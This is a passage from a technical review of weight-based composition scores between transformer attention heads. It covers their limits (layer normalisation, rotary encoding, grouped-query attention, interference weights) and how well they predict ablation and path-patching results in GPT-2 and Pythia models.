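That assumption matters for Merullo and colleagues' method too. If the reader's input direction is an equal mixture of twelve of the writer's output directions, each of the twelve channels scores only about twice the chance level of C², rather than twelve times. The example with equal gains avoids this problem only because the singular value decomposition isn't unique when gains are equal, so one can always choose output directions that include the shared one. Real gains differ, which fixes the directions, and these need not match the ones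 the model uses to communicate.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give reasons to expect singular directions to match features, by which they mean directions in the stream that represent something the model uses. They trained a small model with one attention head to attend whenever particular pairs of features were present, and the singular directions of W_QK lined up with those features. They prove that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly through the space. With features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine in their small model was still above 0.75.

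The features in a real language model are unknown, so the researchers tested whether a few channels account for most of a head's attention to a token, as they should if the singular directions match the features. In the IOI heads of Pythia-160m, one to four channels were typically enough. When the researchers rotated the singular directions at random and kept the gains, the attention was no longer concentrated in a few channels. The result supports using singular directions for W_QK, but Merullo and colleagues mostly split W_OV, which these experiments don't cover.

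The same experiments show a problem for scores that weight directions by gain. Franco and colleagues found that the channels that contribute most to attention are often among those with the smallest gains. Suppose such a channel has 1/640 of the reader's squared gain, and one of the writer's output directions matches it perfectly. The writer's channel then has a C² of 1/640, or 0.0016, which is barely above the chance level of 0.0013. Splitting only the writer would therefore miss the link.

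Splitting the reader into single directions as well would find the link, because the score is then the cosine between two directions, which is 1 here. But this requires comparing 4,096 pairs of directions for each of the 28,512 possible links, or about 117 million cosines in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues split both sides only after they had picked a channel, as when they compared L3H0 with L7H9.6.

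## What does a score from weights leave out?

If the composition score C is zero, the product RW is zero, so the writer has no direct linear influence on the reader on any text. A high score shows only that such influence is possible, because the inputs for which the reader takes in much of the writer's output may never occur.

Scores above zero are one-sided too. For any vector u that the writer reads,

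    ‖RWu‖ ≤ ‖RW‖ · ‖u‖ = C · ‖R‖ · ‖W‖ · ‖u‖

Together, C and the two norms therefore set an upper limit on what the reader takes in directly, but they set no lower limit. In GPT-2 small, RW has rank at most 64, so the reader receives nothing for at least 704 mutually perpendicular input directions, however high the score.

### Inputs that never occur

The Frobenius norm weights all input directions equally, but a trained model's inputs can vary much more along some directions than others. Wang reports, for example, that a single dimension accounts for 43% of the residual stream's variance in GPT-Neo-125M.

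The definition extends easily to real inputs. Let M be the average of u uᵀ over some body of text, where u is again what the writer reads. The average of ‖RWu‖² is then tr(RWMWᵀRᵀ), which gives an input-weighted score:

    C_M² = tr(RWMWᵀRᵀ) / (‖R‖² · tr(WMWᵀ))

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary C².

In the earlier example with d = 4, the writer wrote e1 with gain 3 and e2 with gain 1, the reader took in only e1, and C was 0.42. Suppose that on real text the input to the strong channel has a variance of 0.01 and the input to the weak channel has a variance of 1. If the two inputs are uncorrelated, the writer's effective squared gains are 0.09 and 1 instead of 9 and 1, and the score falls to 0.13. If the first input never occurs, the reader receives nothing.

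For a head in layer 0, one can approximate M without running the model, because the head's inputs are averages of token and position vectors, which are weights. The matching matrix of Elhage and colleagues includes the token vectors in the same way. For heads in later layers, computing M requires running the model on text, so C_M no longer depends on weights alone.

### Signals that attention discards

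In V-composition, the reader multiplies the writer's output at each position by its own attention to that position. If the writer puts its signal at "fox" and the reader attends elsewhere, the reader doesn't pass the signal on, even if C_V is high.

In K-composition, the writer changes the reader's attention scores, but the softmax cancels any change that is equal at all positions. Let s_ij be the score for positions i and j, and suppose the writer adds c to it for every j:

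    before:  A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)
    after:   exp(s_ij + c) / Σ_k exp(s_ik + c) = eᶜ exp(s_ij) / (eᶜ Σ_k exp(s_ik)) = A_ij

A head can realistically attend to the first token from every position. It then writes the same vector everywhere, which shifts all the reader's keys equally and leaves the reader's attention pattern unchanged. This is only approximately true with layer normalisation, which can scale the same vector differently at different positions. The reader's C_K with this head could still be among the highest in the model.

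If the writing head adds a vector δ to the query, the attention score at each position changes by the dot product of δ with that position's key. These changes cancel in the softmax only if every key has the same dot product with δ, so a writing head with constant output can still redirect attention through Q-composition.

The effect of a change also depends on how concentrated the reading head's attention already is. With two positions and equal scores, raising one score by 1 moves that position's attention weight from 0.50 to 0.73. If the position already has a weight of 0.99, the same change only raises it to 0.996.

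Weights alone can't show which of these cases applies. When the model runs on a text, one can remove the part that would cancel by subtracting the writer's average output across positions before measuring its effect on the keys.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) avoids the softmax by recording a model's attention patterns on a prompt and holding them fixed. The resulting graphs show what information moves between positions but not why the model attends to those positions, so the graphs leave out Q- and K-composition. The composition score includes both but ignores the softmax, which determines their effect.

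### Layer normalisation

Most of layer normalisation is a fixed linear map, which one can fold into the weights. Write 1 for the vector of d ones, σ(x) for the spread of the stream's coordinates at a position, and γ and β for the learned scaling and shift. Then

    LN(x) = diag(γ) H x / σ(x) + β,    with H = I − 11ᵀ/d

where H subtracts the mean. Substituting this into the key gives

    W_K LN(x) = W̃_K x / σ(x) + W_K β,    with W̃_K = W_K diag(γ) H

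The same step works for W_Q and W_V. The composition score should use W̃_K instead of W_K, because the head applies W̃_K to the stream.

Skipping this step can change a score a lot. We can see this in the earlier d = 4 example if we ignore the subtraction of the mean and set γ to 4 for e1 and 1 for the other coordinates. If the reader's queries don't read e1, folding raises the gain on e1 from 1 to 4 and keeps the gain on e3 at 2. C rises from 0.42 to 0.85, as it did when we swapped the reader's gains.

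The usual preprocessing also subtracts the mean from each writer's output. This leaves the numerator of C unchanged, because the reader's folded matrix already ends in H and applying H twice is the same as applying it once. But it shrinks the writer's norm in the denominator from ‖W‖ to ‖HW‖, so C rises, contrary to Wang's claim that no score changes. The rise is less than 0.1% for a writer with an average share of its squared gain along the all-ones direction, but would be 41% if that share were half.

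*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that preprocessing changes composition scores substantially and counts this as a limitation of the score. But some of the change is a correction, because a score from unfolded weights is computed from a matrix that the model never applies to the residual stream. Still, scores from two studies are comparable only if both prepared the weights in the same way. Preprocessing can also affect the paper's own score, the projection kernel, which measures how closely the subspace one head writes to lines up with the subspace another reads from. The kernel ignores gains, but scaling the coordinates unequally changes the angles between subspaces.

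#### The constant terms

Folding leaves constants such as W_K β, to which GPT-2 adds learned biases. Call the total constant q₀ for queries and k₀ for keys. The attention score, again without the constant 8, is

    (W̃_Q x_i/σ_i + q₀)ᵀ (W̃_K x_j/σ_j + k₀)

The two terms that contain k₀ are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax, but the term q₀ᵀ W̃_K x_j/σ_j does not. This term lets a writer draw attention to a position regardless of the content at the query position, and W_QK doesn't include it. Weights alone are enough to repair the omission, because q₀ᵀ W̃_K is a single row that one can score against the writer as if it were a neuron's input direction.

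#### The factor that depends on the input

The division by σ(x) can't be folded into the weights, because σ(x) varies with position and text. Wang points out that it divides everything a reader takes in at a position by the same number, so it doesn't change which writer ranks highest for that reader. But it makes the strength of each link vary with the text, and these variations multiply in a chain of several heads.

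Dividing by σ also lets a writer affect a reader without writing in any direction the reader reads. Suppose the residual stream at some position has length 30 after subtracting the mean, and the writer adds a perpendicular vector of length 40. The length becomes 50, so σ grows by a factor of 5/3 and the reader's existing input from that position shrinks to 0.6 of its size. This can happen even when C is zero, so a zero score rules out only linear influence.

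Ameisen and colleagues handle the division in the same way as attention, by recording its value on a prompt and keeping it fixed.

### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, but many newer models, including Pythia, use rotary position encoding. Just before taking the dot product, these models rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The standard W_QK leaves this rotation out.

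The consequence for the score follows from a short derivation. Let Φ_i be the rotation at position i, a matrix of size d_head by d_head. Two such rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance Δ = i − j, so the attention score is

    (Φ_i W_Q x_i)ᵀ (Φ_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ Φ_Δ W_K x_j,    with Φ_Δ = Φ_iᵀ Φ_j

With rotary encoding, a head has a different query-key matrix for each distance Δ between tokens, W_QK(Δ) = W_Qᵀ Φ_Δ W_K, where Φ_Δ is the rotation for that distance. The matrix without the rotation is the one for Δ = 0, which applies only when a token attends to itself. C_K and C_Q depend on Δ, but C_V doesn't, because rotary encoding doesn't rotate the values.

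A head with two internal coordinates shows how large the difference can be. Its first key coordinate is the stream's e1 component and its second is the e2 component. Its first query coordinate is the e3 component and its second is always zero. Suppose the rotation is 30 degrees per token of distance. For a writer that writes only e1, C_K is |cos(30° × Δ)|:

| Distance between query and key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
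|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_K for a writer of e1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C_K for a writer of e2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |

The standard score is wrong for both writing heads at a distance of three tokens. Real heads have many pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds, so their scores should change less abruptly with distance.

The repair takes little compute. In Wang's shortcut, the squared numerator for K-composition becomes tr(Xᵀ Φ_Δᵀ g_Q Φ_Δ X g_V), and ‖W_QK‖² becomes tr(Φ_Δᵀ g_Q Φ_Δ g_K). The product X takes a lot of compute, but it is the same for all distances, so it can be computed once. The distances still have to be chosen. For a head that always attends to the previous token, Δ = 1 is enough, but an induction head has to work at whatever distance a word repeats.

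Wang includes the rotation when he explains how position enters the Pythia models, but his formulas for scores between heads omit it, and he doesn't discuss the difference. If his code follows those formulas, his K- and Q-composition results for Pythia describe tokens attending to themselves. These include the finding that 84% of K pairs in Pythia-6.9B score above chance. His V-composition results and all his GPT-2 results are unaffected. Pythia's published settings rotate only a quarter of each head's coordinates, which limits the error, but measuring how much would require recomputing the scores at other distances.

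The projection kernel avoids this problem because it compares the writer's output with the subspace that W_K reads, which doesn't change when a head's internal coordinates are rotated. But this comparison leaves out how the queries use each key direction, which the composition score takes into account.

### Shared keys and other attention designs

In GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them to save memory. The heads in a group share W_K and W_V, but each has its own W_Q and W_O. One can still compute W_QK and W_OV for each head, so the formula for C still works.

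When a group of heads shares keys and values, their scores are not separate pieces of evidence. For K-composition with a given writer, the product X = W_K W_O is the same for every reader in the group, and the readers differ only in how their queries weight it. A writer that matches the shared keys well will probably score highly with the whole group, even if only one head uses the link. The projection kernel can't distinguish these heads for keys or values, because it doesn't use the queries. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, one of the models in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, has 14 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so a writer has the same kernel value for the keys of seven heads.

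Some recent models, such as Qwen3, also normalise the queries and keys before taking the dot product. This adds another division that depends on the input, and it weakens the case for using W_QK instead of W_K. The reason for using W_QK was that a key direction has no effect if no query matches it. With normalised keys, writing along such a direction makes the key longer before the division, which reduces the effect of all the other directions.

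DeepSeek-V2 and its successors compress the residual stream into a narrower vector, normalise it, and compute the keys and values of all heads from the result. The keys therefore come from two matrix multiplications with an input-dependent division between them. In models with sliding-window attention, some layers can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, but the score between two heads is the same whether or not the writer's signal is within the reader's window.

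### Routes through other components

RW covers only the path on which the writer's output reaches the reader unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path between the units they study: straight through the residual stream, through attention heads that move the signal to another position, and through other units that transform it. The strength of the first kind depends only on the weights and on how active the source is. The strength of the other two also depends on attention patterns or on which units in between are active.

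In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 0 can influence a head in layer 11 through any of the 33,792 MLP neurons or 120 heads between them. A pair with a low C may therefore still have a strong indirect link.

Wang scores both halves of a route through a neuron. If r is the neuron's input direction and w its output direction, both of length one, the scores are

    head to neuron:  ‖rᵀ W_OV‖ / ‖W_OV‖
    neuron to head:  ‖R w‖ / ‖R‖

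Multiplying the two doesn't give the strength of the whole route, because a neuron's output isn't proportional to its input. For example, a neuron might output its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the rest of the stream sets its input at −5, a writer that adds 2 leaves the output at 0. If the rest sets it at −1, the same writer raises the output from 0 to 1.

Routes through neurons matter even for induction, which relies mainly on heads. Wang ranked all neurons in GPT-2 small by how well their output directions match what the model's five induction heads read. Four of the five heads each ranked among the three heads in their layer with the weakest input from neurons. Yet when he ablated the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, 2.7% of the total, the model lost 19.5% of the advantage it normally gains from seeing a random sequence a second time. Ablating random neurons from the same layers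 removed 0.1%. The top 100 neurons accounted for less than 1%, so the effect comes from many neurons that each contribute a little. Ablating a neuron removes its output to everything that reads it, so some of the loss may have come through heads other than the five.

Longer routes through heads have their own matrix products. For example, if a middle head m passes the writer's output on through its values, the matrix for the reader's keys is W_QKʳ W_OVᵐ W_OVʷ. The weights determine this matrix's norm, but the route also depends on m's attention pattern and on one more division by σ.

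### Large weights that do nothing

Even on the direct path, two components can overlap strongly without the overlap serving any purpose. Researchers at Anthropic study this problem in the weights between features. A model can represent more features than its stream has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Some of the weights between unrelated features must then be nonzero, and the researchers call these unwanted weights interference weights.

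Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show this with a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and recovers them. If the columns of a 20 by 100 matrix F are the features' directions, the weights from the original features to the recovered ones are FᵀF. Ideally, FᵀF would be the identity matrix, with each feature connected only to itself.

FᵀF can't be the identity matrix when 100 feature directions share a 20-dimensional space. Suppose every direction has length one, so each of the 100 diagonal entries is 1. The eigenvalues of FᵀF then sum to 100, and at most 20 of them are above zero, so their squares sum to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The matrix's squared entries have the same sum. The diagonal accounts for 100 of it, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 entries between different features. Those entries would all be zero if the directions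 were orthogonal, but their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

These weights survive training because they rarely cause errors. Each feature in the toy model is active only 2% of the time, so two given features are active together in about one case in 2,500. The same crowding raises the composition score for whole heads. C² averages squared cosines, so accidental overlaps always increase it.

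Ignoring small weights isn't enough to remove interference, because real and interference weights can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Training two copies from different random starting points helps tell the weights apart, because the copies tend to agree on the real weights and disagree on the interference weights. The researchers describe all these results as very preliminary.

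#### Filtering by activity

Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in real language models. They replaced a model's MLPs with trained substitutes whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads, much like the score between two neurons but without dividing by the vectors' lengths. For a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game, many of the largest virtual weights led to features not clearly related to games.

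Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V_ij by a measure of how active the source feature i is when the target feature j is active. With a_i and a_j for the two activations and E for the average over text, the preferred version is

    TWERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose a target has activations 3, 0, 1 and 0 on four tokens. One source has activations 2, 0, 2 and 0 on the same tokens, and a virtual weight of 0.5. Its average activation, weighted by the target's activations, is 2, so its TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Another source has activations 0, 5, 0 and 5, and a virtual weight of 10. It is never active on the same token as the target, so its TWERA is 0. When connections were ranked by TWERA, many more of the game feature's strongest ones made sense.

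The filter has its own drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small virtual weights get a high TWERA because the two features are so often active together. In those cases, the ranking reflects the text more than the weights. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If one feature works by keeping another switched off, the two are rarely active together, and the filter discards an important link.

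They also restricted the features to a narrow task, keeping only those active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable without further filtering.

#### An example in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found an interference weight and measured the harm it does. They trained a one-layer transformer with a stream of width 256 and no layer normalisation, so the products of its matrices are exact. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse.

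The researchers then estimated how much each of the model's virtual weights changes the predictions, and whether removing it raises or lowers the error. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. But the size of a weight can be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also useful ones. Similarly, neuron pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 in Wang's scores have a median correlation of 0.31 in their activity on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

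When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of virtual weights that least affected predictions, the model's error rose by only 0.01 nats, on a total of about 3.3. Choosing which weights to remove required measurements on about 537 million tokens. The remaining weights were still hard to interpret because there were so many. Expanding the model into virtual weights had increased the number of weights from 2.9 million to about 331 million, and nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average.

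These filters apply to single features and tokens, not to whole heads. The input-weighted score C_M partly filters heads in a similar way, because it discounts directions the writer rarely uses. But it can still be high for a reader that never attends to the positions where the writer is active. A closer counterpart to TWERA would weight the writer's output at each position by the reader's attention to it, which requires recording both heads while the model processes text.

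## How well do the scores predict what a model does?

If a high composition score marks an important link between two heads, cutting that link should change what the model does on at least some texts. The test has to cut only that link and leave the rest of the model intact. Ablating the whole writing head is too crude, because its output also reaches every other later component. In GPT-2 small, for instance, ablating L4H11 changes the input of all 84 heads in layers 5 to 11 and of eight MLPs, while a composition score concerns only one of those links.

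### Cutting one link

Path patching, the method that established the links of the IOI circuit, does this by changing what one head receives from another. For K-composition, with o_j for what the writer adds at position j, it can work like this:

1. Run the model on the original text. Save the writer's output o_j and the stream x_j that the reader takes in, and note how strongly the model prefers the right answer.
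2. Run the model on a second text that lacks the information of interest, such as an IOI sentence with three unrelated names. Save the writer's output there, o′_j.
3. Run the original text again, but compute the reader's keys from x_j − o_j + o′_j instead of x_j. The reader's queries and values still use x_j, and so do all the other components that read the stream at that point.
4. Let the later layers respond to the reader's new output, and measure the preference again. The change is the effect of the link.

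For Q- or V-composition, step 3 replaces the input to the queries or values instead. This version cuts only the path that the composition score describes, whereas the version used to find the IOI circuit also includes paths through MLPs.

The measured effect and the score share a matrix. The writer's output is o_j = W_OVʷ u_j, so if we ignore layer normalisation, step 3 changes the reader's attention score for positions i and j by

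    x_iᵀ W_QKʳ W_OVʷ (u′_j − u_j)

C_K measures the size of the product in the middle. The text determines the vectors on either side, and the softmax and the later layers determine what the change does to the answer. A test of the score therefore has to show how well it predicts the final effect without any of this information.

For GPT-2 small, such a test would patch all 28,512 links on a range of texts and check whether links with higher scores have larger effects. With 100 pairs of texts, this takes about 2.9 million patched runs, which is practical for a model this small. The test should compare links of the same kind that span the same number of layers, since both scores and effects may vary with depth.

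Wang doesn't make this comparison. His experiments remove heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues came closer by zeroing single channels of the S-inhibition heads, but only for a few pairs of heads that earlier work had already identified.

Even measured effects are an imperfect standard, because a model may have several routes to the same answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this with ACDC, an automated search that patches links and drops those with little effect on the output. In their copying task, each prompt contained five words, then a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five word sets (four frequency ranges and one mixed set), which gave 75 circuits.

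In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC kept only 2.8% of the links on average. Two searches with different samples from the same set of words shared, on average, less than 40% of their combined links. These differences hardly mattered for the task. In the four larger models, the links shared by most of the five sets of words alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Many links are therefore replaceable, and a small effect may only mean that another route took over.

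The route from previous-token heads to induction heads was much more stable. The circuits for all five sets of words shared between 85% and 100% of it. A useful score should find links like these, which the search keeps regardless of the sample, but it shouldn't be expected to find links that the search keeps in one run and drops in the next.

### Removing a group of heads

In his main test, Wang checks whether a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small copies from earlier text. To find the group, he compares each link's score with the scores of other links of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and keeps the 1,051 links that stand out. A clustering algorithm then divides the connected heads into five groups, with more links inside each group than expected by chance. The group he tests is the one that contains all five induction heads.

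Each prompt in Wang's test is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. The model can predict the second block by copying the first, which is itself unpredictable because its tokens are random. Wang measures the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. In GPT-2 small it is 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, where the typical probability of the correct token is about 0.81. The difference of 12.40 nats is the model's gain from copying.

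Wang uses mean ablation, averaging over all prompts and positions. When he ablates the five induction heads, the loss becomes 12.51 on the first block and 7.65 on the second. The gain falls by 60.8%, to 4.86 nats. For comparison, he ablates five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads ablated | Number | Gain lost | Random sets: median (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% (0.6%) |
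| The group without L4H11 and the induction heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% (36.1%) |
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% (1.4%) |
| The group without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% (3.5%) |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% (4.9%) |

The first row shows that a high score does not necessarily predict a large effect. L4H11 has the highest K-composition score of any writer with each of the five induction heads, yet removing it reduces the model's copying gain by only 1.9%. Removing the other 24 heads as a group also has little effect, and removing one random set of the same size did more damage. But when Wang removes all 25 heads together, the loss is 72.9%, far more than 15.4%, the sum of the two separate losses. He concludes that the group contains heads that can stand in for one another. If so, the scores can be used to find backup heads that a search for induction heads by their attention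 patterns would miss.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also finds a much larger effect when it removes previous-token heads together. It selects eight or nine such heads in each of three models by their attention patterns. Removing them lowers accuracy on repeated random sequences from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. This is weak evidence because the starting accuracies are so low. Removing random heads lowers OLMoE's accuracy to 1.30% and raises OLMo's to 2.20%, which is a bigger change in OLMo than removing the previous-token heads produces.

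#### Larger models

Wang repeated the group ablation in five other models, each time with the group that holds most of the induction heads. The table below gives medians for two kinds of random set. One kind has the same number of heads per layer as the group. The other has the same total number, all from outside the group. GPT-2 small's control differs slightly from the one above because Wang drew new random sets.

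| Model | Heads in group | Gain lost: five induction heads | Gain lost: whole group | Random, same layers | Random, outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
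| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium provides the clearest support. Ablating its five strongest induction heads has little effect, but ablating the group of 47 does substantial damage, and ablating random sets does little. In GPT-2 large, the group is a quarter of all heads, and ablating it raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so part of the effect is general damage to the model. A figure above 100% means the model predicts the second block worse than the first. In GPT-Neo, ablating almost any set of heads does serious damage, so Wang treats the result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

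In Pythia-2.8B, the group fills more than half of many layers, so the random sets for the same layers had to include 222 of its heads. These sets removed 90.5% of the gain, while 443 heads from outside the group removed only 2.9%. The weights thus separate heads that matter for copying from heads that don't, but only coarsely, since about half of the group, together with other heads, removes nearly as much of the gain as the whole group.

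#### A group is not a set of links

Wang derived the groups from the weights, but chose which one to ablate by looking for the induction heads, which he had identified by running the model. Most random sets of 30 heads contain few induction heads, so they are a weak control. A stricter control would combine the five induction heads with 25 random ones. Ablating only the group's non-induction heads still removes 72.9% of the gain, which partly answers this objection.

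A more basic limit is that ablating a head removes everything it writes, whichever components read it. So the result for the 30 heads would be the same even if every link Wang drew between them were wrong. A group can even pass such a test when no links between its members are possible. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads in OLMo 1B that are active together, and one group consisted of five heads in layer 0. Removing them raised the loss on repeated sequences by 1.85 nats, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of these five can read what another writes.

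Testing a circuit's heads can give very different results from testing its links. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated each of their circuits in two ways. In the first, only the selected links carried normal signals. In the second, any component with at least one selected link could send normal signals to every later component, which made the circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. Wang's result could likewise hold for the heads even if his list of links were poor.

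His neuron ablation, described earlier for GPT-2 small, uses the scores more directly, to choose which neurons to remove. In Pythia-160m, removing the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons reduced the gain from copying by 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. Removing the top 300 reduced the gain by only 4.2%, while one random set reduced it by 17.9%. As in GPT-2 small, the effect was clear only when many neurons were removed.

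All these experiments concern copying. Wang leaves open what the other four groups in GPT-2 small do, so those groups don't test whether the scores predict any other behaviour.

### Removing two directions

Wang also uses the scores to look for directions of the residual stream that many heads share. For a direction v of length one, he computes the squared score with each head's four matrices separately. In the notation used here, the sum over the heads is vᵀSv, with

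    S = Σ_heads ( W_QᵀW_Q/‖W_Q‖² + W_KᵀW_K/‖W_K‖² + W_VᵀW_V/‖W_V‖² + W_O W_Oᵀ/‖W_O‖² )

Wang adds similar terms for the matrices that turn tokens and positions into stream vectors and those that turn the stream into predictions. The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the model's matrices use most. He takes the top ten and selects the two that match position vectors most strongly relative to how strongly they match token vectors, because induction depends on position. He puts these two directions in the columns of a d by 2 matrix V and replaces x by x − VVᵀx before every layer and before the final prediction.

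This eliminates 82–96% of the copying gain in six models, while removing two random directions eliminates at most 3%. Wang leaves out GPT-Neo, where removing random directions already eliminates 60–98%. The table compares his directions with the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text, found by principal component analysis (PCA) of activations from the middle of the model. Each cell gives the share of the copying gain eliminated and the increase in loss on ordinary text.

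| Model | Wang's directions | PCA on activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 nats | 87.4%, +7.0 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 nats | 88.5%, +7.7 nats |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 nats | 86.6%, +3.4 nats |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 nats | 42.0%, +3.8 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 nats | 78.0%, +7.2 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 nats | 84.5%, +8.2 nats |

The deletion severely damages the models' ability to predict ordinary text, especially in the Pythia models. A rise in loss of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the right token by 3.7, and a rise of 9.7 divides it by about 16,000. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models can hardly predict text at all after the deletion. They also stop copying, as expected with this much damage. In GPT-2 small, ablating the whole group of 30 heads removed slightly more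 of the copying gain than the deletion did, but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats.

Wang points out that the loss on the second random block rises to near that of the first, as expected if copying stopped. This is a fair reply to the worry that the gain shrank for some other reason. It doesn't show that the damage is specific to copying, because even an intact model can't predict the first block, so most kinds of damage wouldn't show up in the loss there.

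In GPT-2 medium and large, the directions from activations remove more of the copying gain than Wang's do, but they also do more damage on ordinary text. Wang's method has its clearest advantage in GPT-2 small, where it removes more copying and does much less general damage.

The method also needs activations for the Pythia models. These models use rotary encoding and have no matrix of position vectors, so Wang runs each one on 32 sequences of random tokens and averages the stream at each position. The ten candidate directions still come from the weights, but he uses these averages to choose two of them. When he instead chose the two with the largest eigenvalues in Pythia-160m, the deletion removed 46% of the gain rather than 95.8%.

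The experiment tests the composition score only indirectly, because S adds up how much each matrix uses a direction and contains no term for a pair of heads. S also uses W_Q and W_K separately, so rescaling a head's internal coordinates can change S without changing what the model does. The experiment shows that a few widely used directions are important, which could be true even if the scores for individual links were uninformative.

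### Scores from running the model

A score can also include the vectors that the weights leave out. *Every Component Is a Lookup* does this by running the model on a prompt and splitting each attention score into the parts that earlier components contributed. For a given position i, the strength of a writer's influence on a reader's keys is the standard deviation of

    x_iᵀ W_QKʳ o_j / √d_head

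over the positions j. A contribution that is the same at every position has no spread and counts as zero, which matches what the softmax does with it.

The paper compares these scores with the effects of removing components. For each component tested, it adds up the component's scored influence on all later attention heads, then subtracts the component's output from those heads' inputs and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Across 156 removals in Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation within layers between total influence and the increase in prediction error was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two rankings agree exactly. The same procedure for later MLPs gave 0.90. Across the Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

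These correlations are high, but they measure each component's total influence, not links between two heads. Differences in size probably raise them too, since a component that writes large vectors tends to have both a high score and a large effect. The composition score divides out the writing head's overall strength, so we have no reason to expect it to do as well on the same test.

The paper's ranking of the heads that feed each reader in the IOI circuit comes closer to testing single links. The table shows the results for all the expected writers, with layer 0 excluded from the ranking.

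| Link in the IOI circuit | Median rank of expected writer | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name-mover, through queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition, through values | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-inhibition, through values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token to induction, through keys | 3 | 98% |

The method also identifies the right kind of composition. When it ranks writers into the name-movers' keys instead of their queries, an S-inhibition head appears in only 48% of cases, at a median rank of 10. Scores from weights already rank L4H11 first for the induction heads' keys, so running the model helps most with the S-inhibition heads, whose links whole-head scores didn't reliably identify.

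A large contribution still doesn't prove that a link matters, so the paper repeats the analysis on matched sentences without a repeated name to find which contributions are specific to the task. Known writers in layers 2 to 6 then appear 30–70 percentage points less often, and those in layers 7 and 8 about 15 points less often. Other writers appear at most 19 points less often, and neither group changes much in layer 0. This comparison requires only one model run per prompt, with no patching or training, but it needs a task and a suitable control sentence.

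Xu groups heads from their activity alone. He runs a model on 2,000 texts and records each head's largest attention weight at one position. He marks each value as above or below that head's median, estimates how each head's mark depends on all the others, and clusters the heads. The groups passed his ablation test in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, both on repeated random sequences and on natural text. The evidence from the random sequences is limited because OLMo completed them correctly only 1.0% of the time before any ablation.

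The method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. After Xu sorted the texts by which MLPs they used, the clustering signal was 3.05 standard deviations above that of random sorting, but removing the group he found improved the model's predictions. Activity has the advantage of showing which heads respond to real text, but heads can be active together just because they share an input. The failure shows why a large z-score, whether from activity or from weights, can't replace an intervention.

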